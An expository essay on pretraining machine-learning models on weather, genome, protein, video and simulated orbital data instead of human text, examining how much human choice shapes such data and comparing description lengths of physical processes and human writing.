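# Pretraining on sensor, video and scientific measurement data instead of human writing

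## Training on measurements and training on human writing

Pretraining is the first and usually the longest stage of building a large machine-learning model. The model receives part of a record and predicts the rest. An optimisation procedure compares the prediction with the actual record and adjusts the model's internal numbers, called weights, to make similar predictions more accurate. In this stage, language models train on text that people wrote, while other large models train on weather maps, genomes, protein chains, video or planetary orbits.

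Physical data are records whose content depends mainly on a physical or biological process and an instrument, rather than on a person's choice of words. A dataset's source is the process that produced it, such as an atmosphere, evolution, the scene in front of a camera or a human author. A model that learns from physical data might learn things that human authors don't know. Its behavior might also be harder to predict, because most people know much more about how other people write than about how a genome sequence continues.

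### Pretraining as prediction

A model's predictions usually take the form of probabilities. If the source produces a record x with probability p(x), and the model gives that record probability q(x), the standard measure of error is the cross-entropy loss:

L = −Σ p(x) log q(x) = H(p) + D(p‖q)

The sum runs over all possible records. For a sequence, −log q(x) is the total of −log q(xᵢ | x₁, …, xᵢ₋₁) over its elements, so the loss at each position is higher when the model assigned less probability to the element that came next. With base-2 logarithms, the loss is measured in bits. It is one bit if the model gave the correct element a probability of a half, and about ten bits if it gave it one in a thousand. H(p) is the entropy of the source, a measure of how unpredictable the source is. D(p‖q), the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is the extra loss from errors in the model's probabilities, and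 training can reduce only this part.

The formula has no term for what produced the data. In *Scaling Laws for Autoregressive Generative Modeling*, Henighan, Kaplan and colleagues (2020) trained transformers with the same loss on images, video and mathematics problems, and compared the results with earlier ones for language. In the new domains, the loss fell smoothly towards a constant as models grew, and they interpreted that constant as an estimate of the source's entropy. They could not get a meaningful estimate of the entropy of language, even from the largest models of the time.

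Many models of continuous quantities such as temperature output a single number and are trained to minimise its squared error. This is equivalent to minimising cross-entropy if the true value is assumed to follow a normal distribution of fixed width centred on the prediction. When several futures are possible, the prediction with the lowest expected squared error is their average, which may not resemble any of them.

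### The prior in a trained model

In statistics, a prior gives the probability of each possible answer before the evidence is known. A pretrained model has a prior in the sense that its weights fix a probability for every possible record before it receives any input. The input then narrows that distribution to the records consistent with it. The prior depends on the training data and on the learner's inductive bias, which is its tendency to prefer some generalizations over others when the data allow several.

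Solomonoff induction, which Ray Solomonoff described in the 1960s, is a theoretical predictor that starts without any training data. It considers every program that a universal computer can run and gives a program of ℓ bits the weight 2^−ℓ, so a program ten bits shorter than another starts with 1,024 times the weight. It then drops the programs whose output conflicts with the data so far and predicts with the weighted vote of the rest. The length of the shortest program that outputs a given string is the string's Kolmogorov complexity, so the scheme prefers explanations that are short in this sense. It applies the same rule to measurements of a storm as to the text of a novel. The choice of universal computer changes the weights by a bounded factor. No real machine can carry out the full calculation, so Solomonoff induction serves as a point of comparison rather than a practical method.

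A model trained on human text, by contrast, acquires a human-data prior. This is the set of expectations about what usually comes next that it learns from human-made data, including the knowledge, errors and habits in those data. For example, Lin, Hilton and Evans (2021), in *TruthfulQA*, asked several sizes of GPT-3, an early OpenAI language model, what happens if you smash a mirror. The smallest, with 350 million weights, gave a true but uninformative answer about mirrors reflecting light. The largest, with 175 billion, answered that you will have seven years of bad luck.

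Lin and her co-authors use the term "imitative falsehood" for a false answer that is likely under the training text. The superstition is a likely continuation of the question because people who write about broken mirrors often mention it, and the larger model had learned more accurately what people write. The best model answered 58% of 817 such questions truthfully, against 94% for a human participant, and the largest models were generally the least truthful. The team chose many of the questions because GPT-3 failed them, so the scores are a poor guide to error rates in ordinary use, and the models are long out of date. The mechanism applies more broadly. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025), Kalai, Nachum and colleagues describe pretraining as density estimation, which means fitting the probability distribution that the training text came from. A model that does this well reproduces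 common errors in the text, although they also prove that error-free text would not be enough to prevent false output.

The prior also contains knowledge, and researchers can measure where that knowledge stops. Luo, Shinnick and colleagues (2026), in *A Language Model from 1913*, trained a model with 7.24 billion weights on 54 billion tokens (words or pieces of words) of English from 1700 to 1913. They then gave it descriptions of 2,344 historical events, each with its year, and computed the loss in bits per byte of text. The loss was higher for events after 1913, while the loss of Llama-3.1-8B, a modern model of similar size and design, stayed comparatively flat across the centuries. Llama was also trained on far more text, so the two models differ in more than the date of their training data. talkie-lm's *talkie 13b*, a model of pre-1931 English, allows a closer comparison because it comes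 with a modern counterpart that has the same architecture and training compute. Models also learn attitudes from their training text. *Lüshi-1840* (2026), which presents a model of pre-modern Chinese texts, warns that the model reproduces its sources' views on gender, ethnicity and social hierarchy.

### Four kinds of physical prediction

In *On Neural Scaling Laws for Weather Emulation through Continual Training*, Subramanian, Nigmetov and colleagues (2026) give a model the state of the global atmosphere at one moment and train it to output the state six hours later. Each state consists of 71 variables, such as wind and temperature at various heights, on a grid of 721 by 1,440 points, or about 74 million numbers. The loss is squared error. For longer forecasts, the model takes its own output as the next input, so a one-day forecast takes four steps. The training states come from ERA5, a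 reanalysis, which *Learning to Advect* (2026) describes as combining observations with short-range forecasts from a physics-based weather model. A model can also be trained to predict an earlier state. *Missing the Butterfly and Predicting the Past* (2026) reports on separate networks with identical architectures, one that predicts the next state and one that predicts the previous state.

**DNA and proteins.** Evo 2, a genome model from the Arc Institute and its partners, predicts the next base in a stretch of DNA. Assigning equal probability to the four bases (A, C, G and T) gives a loss of two bits per base. Brixi, Durrant and colleagues trained the larger version on 9.3 trillion bases, and it accepts inputs of up to a million bases (*Genome modeling and design across all domains of life with Evo 2*). Other biological models fill in gaps instead. The Nucleotide Transformer, one of the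 models compared in *How Private Are DNA Embeddings?* (2026), learns to restore hidden pieces of DNA, mostly six bases long, from the sequence on both sides. Protein models commonly do the same with amino acids, assigning probabilities to the twenty standard ones at each masked position in the chain.

Henighan and colleagues trained a transformer on about 100 hours of video clips from the web. A separate network first compressed each frame of 64 by 64 pixels into 256 tokens, each from a vocabulary of 4,096 codes. The transformer then predicted the tokens of sixteen frames in order, each based on all the tokens before it. Guessing at random would give a loss of 12 bits per token, and the fitted loss curve levelled off at about 1.5. Some researchers consider this the wrong target because much of the training goes into predicting texture and lighting. Yann LeCun, the best-known of them, proposes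 predicting a compressed internal description of the coming frames instead of their pixels.

**Planets.** In the experiment of Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, the input is the sequence of positions that the bodies in a solar system have occupied so far, and the output is the next position:

(xᵢ₊₁, yᵢ₊₁) = f(xᵢ, yᵢ, xᵢ₋₁, yᵢ₋₁, …, x₀, y₀)

The team divided each coordinate's range of 100 astronomical units (one unit is the distance from the Earth to the Sun) into 7,000 bins, each about two million kilometres wide. Each bin is a token, and the model learns with cross-entropy, as a language model does. The orbits came from a simulation of Newton's laws, so the case is artificial, but it is the only one of the four in which the experimenters know the complete rule behind the data.

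### The escape argument

Much recent writing on world models starts from a complaint about text. A world model is an internal representation of the state of a system and of the rules by which it changes. Zidan, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *World Models*, argue that language models work in a narrow space of text tokens and so lack a grounded understanding of the physical world. The Physical Intelligence Team at Shanghai AI Laboratory (2026), in *A Definition and Roadmap for World Models*, goes further and holds that the diversity of physical experience in the training data sets the ceiling on how well any system can generalize in the physical world. Views of this kind lend themselves to a longer chain of reasoning, the escape argument, which runs as follows:

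1. A model that predicts text learns the regularities of human authors.
2. Physical data have a source that is not human.
3. A predictor trained on physical data therefore learns the regularities of that source.
4. Human knowledge therefore does not limit the predictor's capability.
5. Asking what a person would write therefore no longer predicts its behaviour.

Step 4 appeals to anyone who hopes for new science, but step 5 is uncomfortable for those responsible for a model's conduct. All five steps are open to challenge, some more seriously than others.

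The broken mirror example leaves little doubt that text models pick up writers' habits. The remaining uncertainty in step 1 is how much of the author comes through. *Chronologic* (2026), which tests how well language models can represent the past, cautions that a model of texts may not be a model of the minds behind them, and that written records are a biased sample of what people did. Texts also contain a lot of information about things other than their authors. A tide table is human writing, but its contents depend more on the Moon than on the clerk who copied it. *AI Deception* (2023) treats predicting how a text will continue and modelling the world accurately as different goals.

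Human decisions enter physical data at several points, which makes step 2 harder to defend. ERA5 contains the output of a weather model that people wrote. Brixi and colleagues left out the genomes of viruses that infect eukaryotes (animals, plants, fungi and their relatives), gave extra weight to regions around genes, and confirmed that Evo 2 predicted the missing viruses badly. Web video shows what somebody thought worth filming, and people are often in it. These decisions don't turn an atmosphere or a genome into a human author. The disagreement is over how much selection and processing a dataset can undergo before "not human" stops being a useful description of it.

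The word "regularities" in step 3 can mean statistical patterns or underlying laws, and the evidence differs between the two. Evo 2 received no labels for genes, yet the probability it gives to a sequence drops markedly when a mutation hits a start codon, the three-base signal at which a cell begins to read a gene. The planet model's predictions accounted for more than 99.99% of the variation in positions it had not met in training. But when Vafa and colleagues trained it further to output gravitational forces, the formulas that best described its answers made no physical sense and differed between samples of solar systems. In *From Kepler to Newton*, Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026) attribute this to the model's design. They replaced the bins with continuous coordinates, added noise to the training inputs and restricted the model to the most recent positions, and they report that representations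 of Newtonian force then appeared. If they are right, step 3 holds only with suitable inductive biases, which in this case people chose.

Moving from step 3 to step 4 requires the further assumption that human knowledge was the limit that mattered, and another limit may replace it. When Subramanian and colleagues extended their weather experiments to a model with 1.24 billion weights, the loss flattened out before reaching the level projected from their smaller runs. They suspect that the amount of data and its resolution in space and time limited the model. They tested one architecture on one dataset, so the result doesn't establish whether the same would happen with other physical data. Still, a model may capture patterns that no person knows and perform poorly in other respects.

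Step 5 assumes that asking what a person would write works well for text models. *3, 7, 14, 17, 42* (2026) gives a small reason to doubt this. In surveys that asked people for a digit from 0 to 9, 28.4% of 1,770 respondents chose 7. Language models after instruction tuning (a later stage of training on requests and suitable answers) also chose 7 most often when the range was ten. With a range of twenty, the resemblance weakened: 14 was the favourite in 12 of 33 test conditions, and 17, by reputation the typical human choice, in only two. The paper attributes much of the pattern to the tuning, so human habit is an imperfect guide even to a model trained on human text. A weather model produces no writing, but a forecaster can still compare its output with what the atmosphere usually does. How far that comparison can replace the human one is a separate question from whether step 5 is true.

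## How much human choice is in physical data

People decide whether to put a thermometer in the Andes, which kind to use and what to do with its readings, but they don't decide how warm the air there gets. Step 2 of the escape argument is that physical data have a non-human source, and the strength of that step depends on how much these decisions affect the data.

### From the process to the training set

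People can influence physical data at five stages: when they choose what to measure, design the instrument, decide which records to keep, process those records, and encode them for a model. Weather data include examples of all five.

Measurements are spread very unevenly across the globe. *WeatherNext 3* (Rasp, Babenko and colleagues, 2026) describes a Google forecasting model trained partly on readings from surface stations. Around 5,000 of these stations are at airports, and roughly 15,000 belong to dense regional networks, mainly in Europe and North America. The model's predictions were strongly biased in the Andes, the Himalayas and some high-latitude seas, where readings are scarce. The team greatly reduced these biases by adding 2,000 "pseudo-stations" an hour at random locations, with values from ERA5 or a physics-based forecast. Accuracy did not fall at real stations held out of training,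 but those stations can't be used to check predictions where nobody measures.

The instrument determines which quantity is recorded. An infrared sounder on a satellite measures radiation at the top of the atmosphere, which depends on air temperature but also on several other things. The reading also changes with the viewing angle, because a slanting line of sight passes through more air than a vertical one. A model that learns from such readings has to learn the instrument's behaviour along with the weather. In *AI-Direct Observation Prediction*, Boucher, Alexe and colleagues (2026) describe a test of this on GraphDOP, a model from the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF). They compared the model's ordinary prediction for a satellite channel with its prediction when the viewing angle was set to zero. They regard the result as evidence that GraphDOP had learned the effect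 of the angle in some form.

Many observations never reach a model. According to Boucher and colleagues, ERA5 uses less than 5% of available observations. *GraphDOP* (Alexe, Boucher and colleagues, 2024) explains how the model's builders made their own selection. They favoured observations that capture the large-scale temperature and moisture structure of the atmosphere, since they wanted forecasts several days ahead. They excluded wind estimates from drifting clouds and water vapour because working out the height of those winds typically requires a weather model.

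Processing starts with calibration, which converts an instrument's raw units into a physical quantity. Researchers may then make further corrections. The GraphDOP team, for example, prepared its satellite data both with and without a standard correction for instrument bias. The team then encoded the observations in 12-hour windows and mapped them onto a mesh of 40,320 points, about 111 kilometres apart. It also gave each satellite channel a fixed weight in the loss, which determined how much an error in that channel counted. Other encoding choices include the 7,000 bins for planetary positions and coarse-graining, which removes small scales, fast changes or some variables from the data.

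### Would other observers have made the same record?

One way to test for human influence on a record is to ask whether it would be the same if other observers had used the same instrument in the same place at the same time. A thermometer reading would be the same apart from small errors, but two writers describing that afternoon from the same window would notice different things and choose different words. Some writing, such as a tide table, would differ little from one writer to another.

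The test keeps the instrument and the place fixed, so it can't detect the effect of choosing them. It covers only a record's content, meaning the values in it. People also influence selection (which records exist and reach the model) and representation (the quantities, units and format in which the model receives them).

Selection can change what a model learns even when every record is accurate. Suppose a natural process produces record x with probability p(x), and people collect and keep it with probability s(x). The model with the lowest possible cross-entropy loss on the resulting dataset gives x the probability

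q(x) = p(x)s(x) / Σ p(x′)s(x′)

where the sum runs over all possible records x′. If two kinds of protein are equally common in nature but researchers sequence one of them nine times as often, the ideal model gives that kind nine times the probability of the other.

This problem affects a model less if it predicts one quantity from another. The location of weather stations affects how much evidence the model has about Himalayan valleys, but not the correct temperature forecast for one. A model with little evidence must rely on its inductive bias or, as in WeatherNext 3, on values from elsewhere.

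### The making of ERA5

Reanalysis is a harder case for the test because no instrument recorded it. Hersbach, Bell and colleagues explain in *Global reanalysis* that ECMWF produces ERA5 with a version of its weather model that was operational in 2016, on a grid with 31-kilometre spacing. The model uses simplified formulas for processes too small for that grid.

Bell (2026), in *Reanalysis methods at ECMWF*, sets out the procedure. A short forecast from the previous analysis supplies a first guess, x_b. The system compares this guess with the observations, y, and searches for the atmospheric state x that minimises a cost:

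J(x) = (x − x_b)ᵀB⁻¹(x − x_b) + (y − h(x))ᵀR⁻¹(y − h(x))

The first term grows as the state departs from the first guess, and the second grows as it departs from the observations. The function h converts a model state into the readings instruments would have given. B and R describe the expected errors of the first guess and the observations, so they determine how much weight each receives. The full calculation also estimates instrument biases.

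For a single temperature, the solution is a weighted average. If the first guess is 10 °C, a thermometer reads 12 °C, and the thermometer's expected error variance is four times that of the guess, the analysis is 10.4 °C. Where there are no observations nearby, the value in the record is the first guess, which is the model's forecast. ERA5 used about 17,000 observations a day in 1940 and 26 million a day in 2021, so the model contributes much more to the early decades than to recent ones.

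Some features of ERA5, ECMWF's reconstruction of past weather, come from its makers' decisions rather than from the atmosphere. Its upper-stratosphere temperature jumps abruptly in 2000, which Hersbach and colleagues call artificial and trace to the choice of B, the matrix that describes the expected errors in the weather model's first guess. Lower in the stratosphere, the model tended to be too cold. From 2000, when new satellite instruments arrived, ECMWF used a version of B that allowed only smaller and more local corrections to the first guess. Bell explains that the system then treated part of the model's error as instrument error, which left an error of about 0.4 °C. ECMWF later issued a corrected dataset that kept the older B until 2006.

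The weather model's assumptions affect the data even when there are observations. Sulphate from the eruptions of El Chichón in 1982 and Pinatubo in 1991 warmed the lower stratosphere. ERA5's model includes this sulphate, but the model for its predecessor, ERA-Interim, did not. Although both systems used observations of the warming, ERA-Interim showed slightly less of it.

A model that trains on reanalysis learns from all of this. *Learning from nature* (Lean, Alexe and colleagues, 2025) points out that reanalysis fills the gaps between observations with physical relationships from a weather model, and that AI systems trained on it learn those relationships. *FuXiWeather2* (2026) calls models trained on reanalysis "reanalysis emulators".

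For ERA5, the test is whether another team would have produced the same record from the same observations. Reanalyses from other institutions give a partial answer. Hersbach and colleagues compared ERA5 and ERA-Interim with reanalyses from NASA and Japan and found that global average temperatures differed little in the lower atmosphere and lower stratosphere, but much more near the top of the stratosphere and above it. On Mars, where there are far fewer observations, three reanalyses cover the past twenty Earth years. They often disagree where observations are sparse, and *MarsNet* (2026) concludes that none of them is an obvious "true" state on which to train a model.

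The human contribution to a reanalysis depends on how densely people observed that place and time. Agreement between different teams' reanalyses is weaker evidence than it seems, because the teams use many of the same observations and similar physics. A dataset made without a physics-based model would provide a better check.

### Weather models without reanalysis

Several recent systems take raw observations as input, but most of them still learn from reanalysis. *End-to-end data-driven weather prediction* (Vaughan, Markou and colleagues, 2024) presents Aardvark Weather as a replacement for the whole forecasting process. Aardvark uses no output from a conventional weather model when it makes a forecast, but it learns from the ERA5 reanalysis during training. One part of the system learns to turn observations into ERA5 states, and a second part learns to turn one ERA5 state into the next.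 The team then fine-tunes the parts together. They also scored the global forecasts against ERA5, so a system that described the real atmosphere better than ERA5 does would have scored worse for it.

*HealDA* (2026) also takes observations as input and ERA5 as the target. *Why we should condition denoising diffusion generative models on windows* (2026) makes the general point that a system may be "model-free" in use and still need a physics-based model in training. FuXiWeather2 trains against both observations and reanalysis, partly to keep its output physically consistent.

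GraphDOP goes further, using no reanalysis fields as input or target. It trained on observations from 2004 to 2021 and learned to predict the next 12 hours of observations from the previous 12. However, Alexe and colleagues used ERA5 forecasts to remove gross outliers from some of the conventional observations. They acknowledge that this makes the dataset partly dependent on reanalysis, and expect to remove the check in a later version.

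The forecasts are good enough to show that a model can learn a lot about the atmosphere without equations from people. In *AI-DOP*, a later update, Boucher, Alexe and colleagues compared GraphDOP with ECMWF's physics-based model at the same resolution for June 2022. In the northern hemisphere outside the tropics, GraphDOP's error for air temperature two metres above the ground started at 1.8 °C, against 2.4 °C for the physics-based model, and GraphDOP stayed more accurate until the fourth day. Higher in the atmosphere, the two were about equal for the first 24 to 36 hours, then the physics-based model did better. The surface comparison may overstate GraphDOP's advantage, because the team scored both models against observations, which GraphDOP trains on directly. GraphDOP's errors were larger in winter, which the team attributes partly to missing data such as snow measurements.

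ECMWF has since used a related model, AIFS-DOP, to make the kind of independent record the test requires. Meteorological Technology International's *Machine learning opens new possibilities for global atmospheric reanalysis* describes a prototype covering 1981 to 2022, with a state every six hours at a resolution of about 112 kilometres. Average temperatures at each latitude were generally close to those in ERA5, with larger differences in some polar regions. The prototype also reproduced storm tracks, El Niño and the warming of the lower atmosphere. This suggests that ERA5's large-scale content comes mainly from the observations. The differences are harder to interpret because the new record is too humid in dry regions and underestimates the strength of hurricanes.

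*Skillful high-resolution weather forecasting independent of physical models* (2026) describes a regional system that learns to produce complete weather maps from scattered stations. Such systems remove the human-written weather model from the data, but people still chose where to put the stations.

### Proteins and genomes

Human choice affects the content of biological databases less than that of reanalysis, but the selection of what they include is more lopsided. The Protein Data Bank, the main public archive of protein structures, developed around X-ray crystallography, which works only if a protein forms an ordered crystal. Proteins in cell membranes and proteins with long flexible stretches often don't, so the archive contains too few of both. Newer methods, especially electron microscopy of frozen samples, have narrowed the gap.

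Another laboratory with the same crystal would usually find nearly the same structure in the rigid parts of the protein. But the result also partly depends on outside knowledge. Crystallographers fit a model of the atoms to a diffraction pattern, using software that already contains the usual lengths and angles of chemical bonds. As in ERA5, prior knowledge affects the result more where the measurements are weak.

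Sequence databases have many entries from humans, laboratory animals, crops and dangerous microbes, and few from most other branches of life. In 2024, Frances Ding and Jacob Steinhardt showed that protein language models systematically gave higher probabilities to sequences from certain species, regardless of the protein. They traced much of this effect to the unequal numbers of sequences in the databases, which is what one would expect from the formula for q(x). Protein designers often treat a high probability as a sign that a protein will work well, so the bias can mislead them, for example when they try to make a protein more stable at high temperatures.

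The bias comes from the choice of organisms and can arise even when every sequence is correct. A second team with the same sequencing machine and the same sample would have read almost the same letters. The choice of organisms is sometimes deliberate, as when Evo 2's developers left out the viruses that infect eukaryotes.

### Internet video and simulations

Video can pass the test of whether someone else would have recorded almost the same data, even when its content is largely human behaviour. If another person had held the same camera in the same position to film someone cooking, the pixels would have been almost identical. But a model that predicts the next frame has to learn something about how people cook.

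Large video datasets show many people and reflect many human choices. *Learning Intuitive Physics May Require More than Visual Data* (Su, LeGris and colleagues, 2025) describes the training data of V-JEPA 2, a video model from Meta, as 22 million samples with more than 1.73 million hours of video, including online tutorials and a collection of clips of human actions. Such videos often have cuts between shots, on-screen captions and camera movements that follow whatever the maker considered important. An object that vanishes at a cut does so because of an editor's decision rather than the physics of the scene.

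According to *A Definition and Roadmap for World Models*, the open internet is the only source of physical data that currently scales to the necessary diversity. The paper lists patterns of human-like action among the contents of web video, along with object permanence and rigidity. It also recommends automated filtering and annotation to extract the useful physical content, which adds another round of selection.

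Some footage is framed less deliberately. Su and colleagues trained a model on 472 hours of video from head-mounted cameras worn by three young children, then tested whether it could tell possible events from impossible ones, such as an object ceasing to exist. It scored 50%, the same as guessing. V-JEPA 2 scored 52%, and people score about 96%. Because both models scored so close to chance, the experiment can't show whether the framing of web video does any harm.

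Simulated data fail step 2 in a different way. Rerunning a program normally gives the same output no matter who runs it, so simulated data pass the test, just as thermometer readings do. But people wrote the rule that produces the values, such as Newton's laws for the planetary orbits. *Missing the Butterfly and Predicting the Past* uses output from a simplified climate model and from Lorenz 96, a small set of equations in which 8 slow variables interact with 256 fast ones, all of them computed rather than measured.

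Simulation removes most human habits from the content of the data but keeps the limits of human knowledge. A model trained on orbits simulated with Newton's laws won't learn superstitions, and it can't discover an error in those laws either, because the data contain no trace of one. This makes simulation awkward for anyone who hopes that physical data will lead to new science.

### What remains of step 2

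Physical data remove most human influence on content when they directly measure a process in which people take no part. Satellite radiances and DNA sequences meet that condition fairly well, and reanalysis meets it where observations are dense. Web video does not, because so much of it shows people, and simulation does not, because people supplied the rule. In every case, people still influence how the data are selected and represented. Step 2 is therefore defensible for some datasets as a claim about what the records contain, but too strong as a claim about the dataset as a whole.

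Researchers can sometimes undo the effects of selection. If they know s(x), the probability that record x was selected, they can weight each record by 1/s(x) in training and recover the natural frequencies, provided that s(x) is never zero. They can also use records that earlier projects ignored. For ERA6, the successor to ERA5, ECMWF has tested data from an infrared instrument that flew on the Nimbus-4 satellite from April 1970 to January 1971. Bell reports significant improvements in the southern hemisphere and the stratosphere. Researchers can also change how a record is represented if somebody kept the original readings. But they can't recover measurements that nobody made, as is the case for most of the southern oceans in 1940.

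## The shortest description of a physical process and of a human author

The law behind the simulated orbits in the experiment by Vafa and colleagues fits on one line, and nobody has written down a comparable rule for novels. If physical processes are simpler than human authors, a model trained on physical data would have an easier target than a language model, because a short rule, once found, can cover cases far outside the training data. Kolmogorov complexity makes the comparison precise, but which one is simpler depends on which part of the data one describes.

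### Measuring the length of a description

In symbols, the Kolmogorov complexity of a string x on a universal computer U is

K_U(x) = min{ℓ(p) : U(p) = x}

where p is a program and ℓ(p) is its length in bits. A million zeros have a very short program. A million coin tosses almost always need about a million bits, because there are far fewer short programs than long strings. Fewer than one string in a thousand can be shortened by ten bits or more.

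The value depends on the computer, but only up to a point. A program for computer V will run on computer U if an interpreter for V comes first, so

|K_U(x) − K_V(x)| ≤ c

where c depends on the two computers and not on x. *Lecture Notes on Algorithmic Information Theory* (2025) gives the example of the programming languages LISP and Python, for which one constant covers every possible string. The theorem puts no limit on the size of c, as *Two-Dimensional Kolmogorov Complexity and Validation of the Coding Theorem Method by Compressibility* (2012) points out. Kolmogorov himself expected reasonable computers to differ by hundreds of bits rather than tens of thousands. *Is Randomness "Native" to Computer Science?* (2008) quotes his conclusion that the complexity of the text of *War and Peace* is practically unique.

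A strange enough computer can still distort the result. In the discussion printed with Charles Bennett's *Complexity in the Universe*, a questioner imagined an operating system that prints the human genome when someone presses H. If that system counts as part of the computer, the genome has a complexity of a few bits. The constant that depends on the choice of computer matters little for a library, but it can change which of two physical laws has the shorter program when the programs differ by a hundred bits.

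No program can calculate K for every string. Running all programs in order of length until one outputs x can fail because some of the shorter ones may run forever, and no general method can identify them all. *A Geometric Coding Theorem* (2026) explains that K can be approached from above by finding shorter and shorter programs. *A Complete Theory of Everything (will be subjective)* (Hutter, 2009) uses a string that begins 110010010000111111. This is the start of π in binary, though it looks like a series of coin tosses.

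Proving that no shorter program exists is much harder. In *From Entropy to Epiplexity*, Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026) cite Gregory Chaitin's theorem that every formal system has a limit L such that it cannot prove that any particular string has a complexity above L. They put L at no more than a few thousand bits for typical computers. So nobody can prove that a long novel has no description as short as, say, 10,000 bits.

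### Law, starting state and noise

A description of a physical record can have three parts: the law, the state of the system at the start, and whatever those two leave undetermined. The third part includes random events, instrument errors and influences from outside the system. Together they give an upper bound:

K(record) ≤ law + starting state + noise and outside influence + constant

It is only an upper bound because some shorter program may exist.

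The sum is easy to do for a cellular automaton, a row of cells, each 0 or 1, that all change together at every step. In the simplest kind, a cell's new value depends on its own value and those of its two neighbours. Three cells can form eight patterns, so 8 bits, one for each pattern, specify the whole rule. Suppose 64 cells form a ring and run for 48 steps. The 48 new rows contain 3,072 cells, and under some rules they look like television static. Yet the 8 bits of the rule and the 64 bits of the starting row determine them all, so the full description is 72 bits plus a fixed program that applies a rule to a row.

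Now suppose the instrument misreads each cell with a probability of 1%. About 31 cells will be wrong, and the description has to identify them. The average cost per cell is the entropy of a coin that lands heads 1% of the time:

−0.01 log₂ 0.01 − 0.99 log₂ 0.99 ≈ 0.081 bits

For 3,072 cells this comes to about 248 bits, more than three times as much as the rule and the starting row together. A longer run makes the difference extreme:

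| Part of the description | 48 steps | 1,000,000 steps |
|---|---|---|
| Rule | 8 bits | 8 bits |
| Starting row | 64 bits | 64 bits |
| Misread cells | 248 bits | 5.2 million bits |

Outside influence can matter as much as instrument error. *Compressibility, laws of nature, initial conditions and complexity* (Chibbaro and Vulpiani, 2017) discusses arsine, a molecule of one arsenic and three hydrogen atoms. Quantum mechanics predicts that an isolated arsine molecule has no single definite arrangement, but experiments find one. Interaction with a very large number of surrounding particles produces this arrangement, so the equation for the molecule alone is not enough to describe it.

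The automaton's state is exactly 64 bits, whereas a temperature or a position has unlimited decimal places. In a chaotic system, even the distant ones eventually matter. Chibbaro and Vulpiani illustrate this with a rule that doubles a number between 0 and 1 and drops the whole-number part:

xₜ₊₁ = 2xₜ mod 1

In binary, each step moves the binary point one place to the right and deletes the digit in front of it. An error in the starting value therefore doubles with each step. Reproducing T steps to a fixed accuracy requires about T extra bits of the starting value, and for almost all starting values those bits have no shorter description. The description of the starting state therefore grows with the length of the record, although the law stays one line long.

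Chibbaro and Vulpiani use this result to argue against the view that laws of nature are simply compressed data. The equation for fluid flow also fits on one line, but the number of quantities needed to describe a turbulent flow grows roughly as R^(9/4), where R, the Reynolds number, is higher for more turbulent flows. At R = 1,000,000, that is about 30 trillion numbers. Chibbaro and Vulpiani broadly agree with the philosopher James McAllister that a law compresses only a regularity a scientist picks out of the data.

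Human choices can also lengthen the description. In an experiment on the bending of light, the experimenter chooses the angles at which the light enters the glass. The list of angles has a short description if they rise in equal steps and a long one if the experimenter picks them at random. Snell's law gives the angles inside the glass in either case. The precision of measurement also affects the length. Zurek's *Algorithmic randomness and physical entropy* (1989) defines the complexity of a physical state only up to an assumed resolution. An extra decimal place of thermometer noise lengthens the description of a weather record without adding anything about the weather.

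### The shortest description of a library

Imagine a library of a million books with 500,000 characters each. One way to describe it is with a statistical model of what authors write, followed by the information needed to pick out these particular books:

L = L(model) + log₂ (1 / P(text | model))

The second term is the model's loss, described in the first section, added up over the whole library. In 1951 Claude Shannon estimated that English carries roughly one bit per letter, which gives 500 billion bits for the text. A model the size of the one trained on pre-1914 English adds about 116 billion bits, at 16 bits per weight. The total is around 616 billion bits, compared with 4 trillion for the same text at 8 bits per character. This estimate is probably high, since Finzi and colleagues warn that counting the stored weights can greatly overstate the information in a model.

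The alternative is to start from physics. Authors are made of atoms that obey physical laws, so a complete simulation of the universe would eventually produce them and their books. Hutter guesses that a program for the known laws of physics would take about ten pages, or 160,000 bits, and that the shortest version might be a tenth of that. Eliezer Yudkowsky's essay *Complexity and Intelligence* gives a lower figure of 500 bits, or whatever length the true laws have, for the whole universe, including all its civilisations and their art.

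A part can need a longer description than the whole. A short program can print every million-digit number, but printing one typical million-digit number takes about 3.3 million bits. The physical description of a library therefore has to include the library's location in the simulated universe. Hutter does a similar calculation for a single person. If about 3 × 10²² stars have ever existed, picking out the Sun takes 75 bits. Picking out the Earth from eight planets adds 3 bits, and picking out one person from 7 billion adds 33, for a total of 111. A place and date for the library would take few more bits than that. On these figures, the laws of physics and a location would describe a million books in fewer bits than the statistical model needs for the text of one book.

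That sum leaves out the starting state and chance. The early universe may have been simple, but quantum theory, as most physicists understand it, gives only the probabilities of events. A full description must therefore add log₂(1/P) bits, where P is the probability of what actually happened. Hutter calls this addition huge. A program that simulates every possible outcome still needs extra information to specify which branch of history contains the library. Yudkowsky estimates that finding the Earth among all the branches takes about as much information as listing the positions of its atoms.

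Tegmark (1996), in *Does the universe in fact contain almost no information?*, reaches a similar conclusion from the many-worlds interpretation of quantum mechanics, in which all outcomes occur. He argues that all the branches together may contain almost no information, while any single branch needs an enormous amount. This assumes that the early universe was simple and that the basic equation of quantum mechanics always holds. *Is the Universe Really So Simple?* replies that the issue is whether physics deals with the information in all the branches or the information that observers perceive. For training data it has to be the information that observers perceive, because every thermometer reading and every book comes from one branch.

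A physical description of a library doesn't need to list every atom. It needs only the accidents that affected the text, but these include the mutations that led to humans, the history of English and the events of each author's life. A statistical model has to include many of the same accidents. For example, it stores English spelling in its weights, and the code for the text itself specifies an unexpected plot turn. The physical description is shorter only if it saves more bits on general facts about people than it needs for the accidents behind them, and nobody knows whether it does.

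A description is usable only if it runs fast enough. Kolmogorov complexity depends only on the length of a program, so Tegmark can ignore how long a simulation takes. But nobody can simulate 14 billion years of cosmic history to predict the next word of a novel, whereas a language model predicts it in a fraction of a second. Finzi and colleagues propose epiplexity partly because the older measures allow unlimited computation. Epiplexity measures the structure that a learner can extract with a fixed amount of computation.

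### Separating structure from randomness

Kolmogorov complexity is highest for strings such as coin tosses, which have no structure to learn. Several measures try to count only the structure. Sophistication, which *Sophistication vs Logical Depth* (2013) traces to Kolmogorov and Moshe Koppel, splits a description into two steps. The first specifies a set S that contains the string, and the second gives the string's position in that set. In the version that Finzi and colleagues use, sophistication is

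min{K(S) : K(x | S) > log₂|S| − c}

Here |S| is the number of strings in the set, K(x | S) is the length of the shortest program that outputs x given S, and c is a small tolerance. The condition means that x is a typical member of S, with no special feature that would allow a shorter description.

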